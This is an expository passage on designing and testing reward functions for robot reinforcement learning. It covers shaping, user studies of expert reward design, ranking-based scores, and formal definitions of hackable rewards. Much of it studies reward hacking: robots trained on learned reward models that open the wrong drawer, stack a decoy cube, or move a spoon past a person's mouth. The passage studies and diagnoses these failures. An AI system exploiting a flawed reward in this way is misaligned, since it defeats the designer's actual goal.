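With γ = 0.99, the robot now receives −0.009 for each step it stands still at a progress of 0.9, which adds up to a discounted total of −0.9 if it waits forever. If it tries to insert the plug, the shaping terms from that point on also add up to −0.9, whether it succeeds or fails. Only the completion reward differs between the two choices, so even a small chance of success makes trying worthwhile. This calculation assumes that the task never ends. With a time limit, the potential must again be zero in the last state.

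On three physical tasks, the average success rate was 85.0 per cent with the full method and 41.3 per cent without potential-based shaping. Tan and colleagues report that robots trained without shaping reached states that were good enough and then stopped making progress.

The completion reward also depends on the reward model, because the program treats the task as complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the model overestimates progress in an unfinished state, the robot can earn the completion reward there, and the shaping cannot correct such errors.

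To reduce such errors, Tan and colleagues use several cameras. Their model correctly classified 92.8 per cent of 180 episodes as successful, partly successful or failed, compared with 83.9 per cent with only one camera view. The robot's hand can hide an object from a single camera, so a second view would probably have exposed the hovering hand of 2017 too. An optional check compares progress estimated from the starting image with progress estimated from the goal image. A large difference suggests that the situation is unfamiliar, so the program gives the new estimate less weight.

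### Opening the wrong drawer

More cameras would not help a model that sees the whole scene but confuses one object with another. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied this problem with a simulated arm and a cabinet. The instruction was to open the middle drawer, and the upper drawer was already partly open. The simulator's record of the drawer positions determined the outcome of each episode:

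- **Success:** the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- **Wrong-object failure:** the task fails, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.
- **Other failure:** the task fails in any other way, usually with little progress.

The reward model, Robometer, received eight frames from one camera and the instruction, but had no access to this record. The reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame.

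The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 per cent of test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Luo and colleagues trained it further with PPO for 5,040 episodes, then tested it from 512 fixed starting points. In a control experiment, they changed only the reward, basing it on how far the middle drawer was actually open. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

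| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five training runs with Robometer as the reward increased both successes and wrong-object failures. Five runs with true completion as the reward increased successes but had no clear effect on wrong-object failures. Wrong-object failures were 9.2 points higher with Robometer than with true completion (95 per cent interval about 5 to 13). Because only the reward differed, it must have caused the increase.

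Even the rise in successes overstates the improvement, because an episode counts as a success if the middle drawer is open, whether or not the robot also opened the upper one. After three more runs with each reward, about half of the additional successes from Robometer training also involved opening the upper drawer, compared with a quarter of those from training on true completion.

The published method penalises the robot at each step, with a smaller penalty when estimated progress is higher. The penalties stop once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer episodes, 89 per cent of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73 per cent of successes. The wrong-object failures also passed it about 60 steps earlier on average, so opening the wrong drawer often spared the robot many steps of penalties.

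Luo and colleagues then tested the policies on a physical Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials. They divided each reward's trials equally among three separately trained policies.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

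Robometer training almost tripled the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer. The two trained groups differed on this rate by 14 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 4 to 25), so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Their success rates do not differ reliably, so a designer who looked only at successes would have had little reason to prefer one reward to the other.

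### Why the usual checks missed the fault

Before training, a designer would normally check that the reward model scores successes above failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer had an AUROC of .850 overall, but only .539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

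The overall figure hid this weakness because only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures. The other 352 mostly had low scores, and the AUROC between successes and those failures was .914. The overall value is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been .76.

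To find out what Robometer had recognised, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer scored 0.75 on average, while videos of it opening the top drawer scored 0.60. The scores reflected whether the robot was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the right one.

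The second usual check is whether success rises during training. It did, but so did wrong-object failures, because both were replacing other kinds of failure. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting policy and drawer layout, and compared episodes from the same starting points before and after training. Over five runs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. As with the table tennis robot that had no backhand, the designer can see the problem only by breaking down the overall rate, in this case by type of failure.

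Accuracy tests still have some use despite these results. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of .83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it. But their comparison included models at different stages of training and measured only success. A policy trained with a more accurate model may well succeed more often overall but also fail more often in one particular way.

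### How training changes the mix of outcomes

Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a formula for training that keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour. Such training maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting policy. The best policy under this penalty changes the frequency of each trajectory according to its reward:

new share ∝ old share × exp(k × reward)

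The number k is the strength of training, and a smaller penalty gives a larger k. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 100 per cent.

The table shows the formula's results for the drawer task with k = 1, treating all episodes with the same outcome as if they had the same reward. The mean reward for other failures follows from the overall mean of 0.32.

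| Outcome | Old share | Mean reward | exp(reward) | Old share × exp(reward) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.260 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | about 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.822 | 58% |

Wrong-object failures become more common because they score far higher than the other failures, even though they score slightly lower than successes. When k is small, an outcome's share grows whenever its mean reward is above the overall mean. To keep wrong-object failures from becoming more common, their mean reward would have to be below 0.32, not just below the 0.64 for successes.

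With k = 2, the formula gives about 30 per cent successes, 23 per cent episodes that end with the wrong drawer open and 47 per cent other failures. After the real training with Robometer, the shares were 27, 25 and 48 per cent. With k = 10, the formula gives 61, 37 and 2 per cent, so almost all the other failures have gone, but more than a third of episodes still end with the wrong drawer open. The mean reward for successes is only 0.03 higher than for wrong-drawer episodes, and this difference takes effect only under much stronger training.

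Real scores vary within each outcome, and very strong training favours the highest-scoring trajectories. Luo and colleagues observed this in a simpler experiment with a diffusion policy, which generates movements by refining random noise in steps. Training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of noise. In two runs with one learning algorithm, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. A designer would have noticed the fault here because success fell.

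Applying the formula to individual episodes avoids the assumption that rewards are constant within an outcome. Luo and colleagues did this for the original experiment, choosing k so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. Over all eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. They may differ partly because the formula only changes how often existing behaviours occur, whereas training can also create new ones.

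### A check before training

Because the rule uses only the starting policy's episodes, a designer can apply it before training:

1. Run the starting policy once from the set of test starting points.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the proposed reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with.

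On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other episode, so the comparison is with the mean over all episodes. The table shows the four cases where the check flagged the reward.

| Reward | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean for all episodes | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
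| Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |

Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, including some on a second task and some with a repaired reward. Its predictions were right in all nine. They made seven of the predictions before training, all except the Robometer predictions in the first and last rows of the table.

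The check takes 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 in one training run. A simulator can label the episodes automatically, and a person can label a physical robot's episodes by watching the videos. On videos of the physical arm from before training, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all episodes, so the check would have flagged the reward there too.

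### Predictions for a stacking task

In the second task, a simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The arm had stacked the decoy in half of its demonstrations, and the starting policy chose between the cubes mainly by position. The policy could therefore stack the decoy instead of the target, so the check compared the scores for these two outcomes.

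Robometer tended to give higher scores when the stacked cube came from the second of the two positions. With a blue decoy, the choice of cube affected the score more than the position did. Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training.

| Target's position | Decoy colour | Mean for decoy stacks | Mean for target stacks | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
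|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | No rise | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated the decoy stacks that Robometer training had made common. In the other two, Robometer training also eliminated them, and the success rate reached 88 and 84 per cent. The same reward model could be harmful or useful on the same task, depending on which cube was in which position.

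The result also shows that the fourth step of the check requires judgement. If Luo and colleagues had compared decoy stacks with all episodes, as on the drawer task, the check would have flagged all three arrangements, two of them wrongly. They avoided this because they had studied how the starting policy chose a cube. Swapping the cubes largely changed which one it stacked, so they knew that the two kinds of stack competed directly. A designer who doesn't examine the policy this way could reject a usable reward.

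### Putting the other objects back

If the check flags a reward, gentler training only slows the problem down. With Robometer, wrong-object failures had increased at every stage of training that Luo and colleagues tested. When they subtracted each video's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer", the ranking got worse, because the model scored videos of the middle drawer higher for the top-drawer instruction than for the correct one.

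Their repair changes the images instead of the reward model. After each simulated episode, the program takes the eight moments that the reward model would see, returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, and redraws the images. It then gives the new images to the same reward model. If the robot has opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction does not name, the new images show that drawer as it was at the start, and the robot appears to have achieved nothing.

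On the drawer task, this lowered the mean score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training with the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training with true completion. On the physical arm, the wrong-object rate was 10.8 per cent with the repaired reward and 24.2 per cent with the original. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent.

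Luo and colleagues also tested redrawing the images without moving the objects back, and wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, was too strict. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had moved another drawer at least that far. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

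The repair also hides any damage to the other objects, because it moves them back. A robot that knocked over a glass while opening the correct drawer would earn the same reward as a careful one. On the drawer task, the repaired reward caused no more unwanted opening of the upper drawer than a reward for true completion did, but neither reward penalises that opening. A designer who cares about the other objects would need a separate penalty.

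The repair also depends on a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it cannot compute rewards during training on a physical robot. One alternative is a small classifier that recognises success. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled drawer episodes and used its output as the reward for the second starting policy. Success rose by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-object failures, but the classifier works only for that task.

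### How far the evidence goes

The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward, and only the drawer task was tested on a physical robot. The choice of tasks may also make the fault look more common than it is, because in both tasks a wrong object was within reach and the starting policy already acted on it in 14 to 20 per cent of episodes.

The check also depends on the designer knowing which failure to look for. A designer who had not thought of the upper drawer would have grouped all the failures together and seen only the reassuring AUROC of .850. The check also can't detect a failure that first appears during training, because the starting policy's episodes contain no examples of it to score.

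Better training data might fix the fault in the reward model. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but those instructions came from other tasks across a very large collection. The model could probably reject most of those pairs by recognising the general type of task, without learning to tell one drawer from another.

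## How experts choose rewards and test them on ranked trajectories

In most of the cases so far, designers chose their rewards by trial and error. They trained a robot, watched the result and changed the reward's terms. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way. They then observed 30 experts designing rewards for a task small enough that the researchers could check every reward exactly.

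### Thirty experts and four numbers

The task was Hungry Thirsty, which does not involve a robot. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the success measure is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers used the four-by-four grid for the rest.

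The participants came from four US universities. Most were PhD students, but seven were advanced undergraduates, so the "experts" varied widely in experience. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward, which assigned a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97 per cent of participants shaped their rewards.

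Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy under the success measure. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 rewards, or 53 per cent, therefore failed to encode the task. Two of the failures look reasonable at first sight:

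| State | Success measure | Participant 23 | Participant 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under participant 23's reward, an agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty earns about 0.45 per step. By a rough calculation, an agent that travels to the food and returns when thirsty earns about 0.6 per step if the food is three steps away, but only about 0.4 if it is nine steps away. At nine steps, the agent usually gets thirsty and has to turn back before it has eaten, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

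Participant 25 explained the numbers by ranking the four states from best to worst, and 83 per cent of participants reasoned similarly. Such a ranking ignores how rewards add up over an episode, which only 30 per cent of participants mentioned.

### A reward that suits only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also found that designers can overfit a reward by tuning it to one algorithm or setting, so that it works poorly with others. Participant 20 tried a reward that produced 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes with DDQN, a widely used algorithm, but submitted another that produced only 1,031.

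Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easier layouts, the researchers judged that 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted. Their test was demanding, because a participant counted as overfitting if any earlier reward did much better than the final one under any of three standard algorithms. The researchers did not use the participants' own algorithms, for which the final rewards may have been good choices. The result therefore mainly shows that a reward chosen with one algorithm often isn't the best choice for another.

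A larger experiment without participants supports this. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked them by the success measure, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. When they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

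The result for the discount factor γ partly reflects a change in the problem, since changing γ can change which policy is best. The learning rate and the algorithm don't affect which policy is best, so the results for them are clearer evidence of overfitting.

The percentages from this study are weak evidence about robot rewards, which have more terms and usually no exactly known best policy, but the mistakes are more likely to generalize. The arm that held its brick instead of stacking it also had a reward that ranked the stages correctly but gave more total reward for staying at a lower stage. Participant 23's reward worked only when the food was close, much as the safe weight in the Striker task depended on the distance to the goal. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to specify the task and another, treated as a setting of the algorithm, to help it learn. A designer can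 then change the learning reward without losing track of the task specification.

### Checks for driving rewards

A designer can also look for faults before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed eight checks and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

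| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no argument that this is harmless |
| Order of preference | The reward prefers a trajectory that people agree is worse |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would |
| Loopholes | A pattern of bad behaviour earns a higher return |
| Missing terms | The reward ignores an outcome that matters |
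| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve the agent's performance |
| Incomplete description | The discount factor, time step or ending conditions are missing |

The second check compares two trajectories, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Knox and colleagues assumed that anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the trajectory with the crash a higher return.

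To test the remaining two, they added a successful trip and asked how likely success must be before the reward prefers driving to staying parked. If G is the return, the threshold is

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

The same calculation gave the success rate above which trying to stack a brick earns more reward than holding it. Knox and colleagues used p to work out how many kilometres per collision each reward requires. None of the nine rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as such a driver would have. One of the nine came from a racing game, for which that standard is unfair.

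If the penalty for crashing is heavy, a car that still drives badly can learn never to move, much as heavy penalties can keep a robot away from the ball. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves.

To check for loopholes, they recommend editing only the bad behaviour out of a recorded trajectory and comparing the returns of the two versions. This is a narrower version of the scripted comparison, and it helps when the flaw is a small habit within otherwise good behaviour. For example, if an arm hesitates before each strike, an engineer could remove the pause from the recording. If the return falls, the reward encourages the pause.

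These checks take human effort. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that nobody can manually verify that a reward never encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving.

### Scoring a reward against a ranking

The preference check gives a yes or no for each pair. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned it into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward ranks the same trajectories by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two orders agree. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

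coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
- X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking.
- Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

The table applies this to four air hockey trajectories. It uses the returns calculated earlier from MushroomRL's code, without the bonus near the goal. The near miss is a hard shot that keeps its speed after missing.

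| Trajectory | Person's rank | Return | Reward's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 199 | 1 |
| Near miss | 2 | 151 | 2 |
| Slow tap | 3 | 30 | 4 |
| Hovering behind the puck | 4 | 60 | 3 |

Four trajectories make six pairs. The reward ranks five pairs in the same order as the person and reverses the pair made up of the slow tap and hovering. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the slow tap and hovering had equal returns, P would be 5, Q would be 0 and X would be 1, and the coefficient would be 5/√30, or 0.91.

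The coefficient counts every pair equally, although some mistakes matter much more than others. A reward that ranked the near miss above the goal but ordered every other pair correctly would also score 0.67. An arm trained well on that reward would learn to miss, whereas the reward in the table still ranks the goal first. A designer therefore needs to see which pairs are in the wrong order as well as the coefficient.

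A person can also rank sets of trajectories and compare that ranking with the sets' average returns. In an example that Muslimani and colleagues use, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who succeeds on 90 per cent of trips and crashes on the rest averages 4 and so ranks above the parked car, though most people would choose the parked car. Under this reward, driving ranks above parking as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash.

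### Changes that leave the coefficient the same

Two rewards that always rank behaviour the same way should get the same score. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, for tasks that never end, the coefficient does not change when a designer multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds a constant to it at every step.

Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged, as long as the trajectories in each compared pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return. If one trajectory starts with the mallet beside the puck and another starts with the mallet far away, shaping subtracts different amounts and can reverse their order.

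In episodic tasks, however, adding a constant to the reward can change how trajectories are ranked. Suppose a designer adds 3 to every step of the air hockey reward. The goal ends its episode at step 60 and gains about 136 after discounting, for a total of 335. The near miss runs for all 120 steps and gains about 210, for a total of 361. The reward now ranks the near miss above the goal, and the coefficient falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Similarly, shaping preserves the ranking in episodic tasks only if the potential is zero when the episode ends.

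### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, again on the four-by-four version of Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, then chose which of two rewards matched it better. Each participant did this under three conditions: with only the two rewards, with each reward's coefficient added, and with the coefficients plus a chart comparing the rankings.

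| Information | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With coefficient and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant. When participants saw only the rewards, 55 per cent did no better than guessing. Participants also took longer on average without the coefficient, but that difference was not significant, and the timings did not include producing the ranking.

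Two features of the study made the coefficient look more useful than it might otherwise have. The "expert" ranking came from the task's success measure, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better, so the coefficient came close to telling participants the right answer. Most pairs also contrasted a very bad reward with a much better one. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward ended with an average of fewer than two steps without hunger per episode, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one. The study shows that practitioners can misread even a badly broken reward and that a score helps them notice, but not how well the score separates two fairly good rewards.

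### Tuning eight weights

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners worked on a harder problem. They chose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The weights were for distance, speed, tilt, leg contact, the use of two kinds of engine, crashing and landing safely. One of the researchers had chosen the better video clip in each of 148 pairs, and participants saw 15 of these pairs.

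After every change to the weights, all participants saw the new returns for both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for the other five participants. The six also reported a lower workload, 2.81 against 4.07 on the seven-point scale, but still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

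The difference in success was statistically significant (p = 0.042) but rests on few people. Four of the five rewards designed without the coefficient never led to a landing on the pad, and the fifth succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Grouping all 11 rewards by their coefficients shows how much a score revealed about the result:

| Coefficient | Number of rewards | Success rates after training |
|---|---|---|
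| 0.24 to 0.42 | 3 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.61 to 0.75 | 6 | 0%, 0%, 17%, 60%, 99%, 100% |
| 0.76 to 0.81 | 2 | 99%, 100% |

Low scores were associated with failure and the two highest with success, but middling scores were almost useless for predicting the outcome. One reward with a coefficient of 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing otherwise. It ranked the clips fairly well, but agents trained on it landed on the pad in only 17 per cent of trials, probably because such a sparse reward is hard to learn from. The coefficient measures whether a reward ranks the right behaviour higher, but not whether an algorithm can find that behaviour.

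### Learning a reward from the score

Since tuning by hand took so long, Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise the coefficient directly. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for this, because it jumps when two trajectories change places and stays flat otherwise, so a small change in the weights usually gives no feedback. They replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC, which minimises

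1 − average of [y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))]

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories in a pair, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if the person preferred the second. The tanh function squeezes the difference into the range from −1 to 1. As α grows, each correct pair counts as 1 and each wrong pair as −1, so the average becomes the ordinary coefficient without ties.

The usual method, which Christiano and colleagues used to learn a reward from human choices, corrects large errors more strongly than Soft-TAC does. Suppose the model gives the less preferred trajectory a return 3 points higher. With α = 1, the pull towards correcting this pair is about 0.95 under the usual method but only 0.01 under Soft-TAC. Ignoring the pair is an advantage if a person labelled it wrongly, but if the label is right, Soft-TAC may fail to correct the model's error.

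Muslimani and colleagues proved that random labelling errors don't change the best solution under Soft-TAC, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some reward in the model's range fits all the true preferences. The proof assumes that α approaches infinity, whereas the experiments used α = 1. The results were as follows, with higher values better except for lap time:

| Task | Soft-TAC | Usual method | Standard reward |
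|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

In Reacher, an arm moves its fingertip to a target, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot hops forward. On the first three tasks, Soft-TAC's advantage was not statistically significant, and both learned rewards fell well short of the standard one.

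The clear gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where a program ranked the driving by lap time. Soft-TAC raised the weight on progress along the track to 7.0. The usual method settled at 0.5 because a few pairs the model couldn't fit cancelled the effect of the rest. In another test, people ranked races from most aggressive to most timid. Cars trained on the "aggressive" Soft-TAC reward collided more often than cars trained on the standard reward, but did not finish significantly higher.

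The coefficient can also grade rewards that other methods have learned. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compared five methods by how well their rewards ranked trajectories from training. Its own method scored highest for a walking robot (0.72) and a standing humanoid (0.63), but on a running task it scored 0.60, while an older method scored 0.88.

### Trajectories nobody thought to include

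A high coefficient shows agreement only on the trajectories that were ranked. The four air hockey trajectories leave out the hard backward strike, which earns 151 if the puck keeps its speed. Suppose a person adds this strike to the ranking in last place. The reward scores it the same as the near miss and higher than both hovering and the slow tap. Of the ten pairs, six are in the right order, three are reversed and one is tied, so the coefficient drops from 0.67 to 0.32 even though the reward hasn't changed.

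Muslimani and colleagues recommend including different kinds of trajectories, for example from partly trained agents with different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93. But the same sampling method produced both the small and large sets, so comparing them can't reveal behaviour that the method never produces. A robot arm can also fail in many more ways than an agent on a grid.

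In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used the coefficient to discard half of the racing rewards that a language model had written, before training agents on the rest. They found that it needed about 100 comparisons to predict comfortably better than chance which trained agents would be preferred. Their system collected only 10 per round for at most four rounds, so the filter probably helped little.

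### Rankings that disagree

The coefficient also depends on whose ranking it uses. In the same racing study, people familiar with the game agreed with one another on 78.5 per cent of pairs. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the share of matching pairs minus 1, so a reward that reproduced one person's choices perfectly would score about 0.57 against another's. A score of 0.6 could therefore come from a faulty reward or from disagreement about what good driving is. If two people ranked the same trajectories, their level of agreement would show how high a score the designer can reasonably expect.

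One person's choices can be inconsistent too. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can match all three choices, and the best possible coefficient is 0.33.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people judge short clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, rather than by total reward. They may then prefer a clip of an arm that starts far from the puck and approaches it well to a clip of an arm that hovers beside the puck, even if hovering earns more reward over those few seconds. A sound reward could therefore score worse because it ranks the clips differently from people. Ranking complete episodes from the same starting position reduces the problem, because every episode then has the same best possible return.

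### Behaviour that appears only after training

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that a learned reward can rank new trajectories almost perfectly and still fail when used to train a policy. The researchers took simulated robots that could already do a task, added varying amounts of noise to their actions, and used the true reward to generate preferences between the resulting trajectories. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from about 52,000 of these preferences, tested the reward on pairs it had not seen, and then used it to train policies.

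| Task | Unseen pairs in the right order | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

These accuracies correspond to coefficients of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.86, all higher than any reward achieved in the Lunar Lander study. In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward increased with the spoon's position along that line instead of its closeness to the mouth, so it kept rising as the spoon went past, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun, although the reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target.

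On every task, the learned reward gave a higher return to the bad policy than to the policy trained on the true reward, so the learning algorithm was not at fault. Training had produced behaviour outside the range of the ranked trajectories, where no one had tested the reward.

One remedy is to add trajectories from the newly trained policy to the ranking and recalculate the coefficient, but it may still look acceptable. Suppose a person ranks one such trajectory last among 12, while the reward function ranks it first and orders the other 11 correctly. Then 11 of the 66 pairs are wrong and the coefficient is 0.67. A more useful warning is that the person ranked the highest-reward trajectory last. Finding this mismatch requires at least one training run, so the designer can use the coefficient to rule out bad rewards before training but still has to watch what the policy learns from the chosen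 reward.

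## When two reward functions agree and how to repair one

A ranking tests a reward only on the trajectories that someone has collected. A stricter test is whether the training reward and the designer's true aim agree about every policy the robot could learn. Almost no pair of rewards passes this test, so researchers have also developed ways to measure how much two rewards disagree and to correct a reward where the disagreement does harm.

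### Hackable pairs of rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the proxy used for training. They call the two rewards hackable if changing the policy can raise the average return under one while lowering it under the other.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable because switching from the attic to the other two rooms raises the true return from 1 to 2 but lowers the proxy return from 1 to 0. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal. Ignoring the kitchen changes the return by at most 1, which can turn a difference between two choices into a tie but cannot reverse it.

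The brick-stacking arm is a less obvious case. The table uses the training returns calculated earlier, including 22.5 for a dropped brick, and a true reward of 1 for a stack and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Training return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the brick | 60 | 0 |
| Stack it every time | 110 | 1 |
| Try to stack it, succeeding 30% of the time | 48.75 | 0.3 |

If the arm could only hold the brick or stack it perfectly, the pair of rewards would be unhackable, since both rank stacking first. But the pair is hackable if the arm can either hold the brick or make clumsy attempts to stack it, because switching from holding to clumsy attempts gains 0.3 in true return and loses 11.25 in training return.

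### Why almost every pair is hackable

The argument is simplest for a robot that can choose between two policies at random at the start of each episode:

1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return. Then one policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both.
2. Let the robot follow the best policy with probability q and the worst one otherwise. As q rises from 0 to 1, the average return rises in a straight line under each reward.
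3. Any other policy earns the same as one of these mixtures under the first reward, and the same as one of them under the second. If the two values of q differ, a mixture between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable after all.
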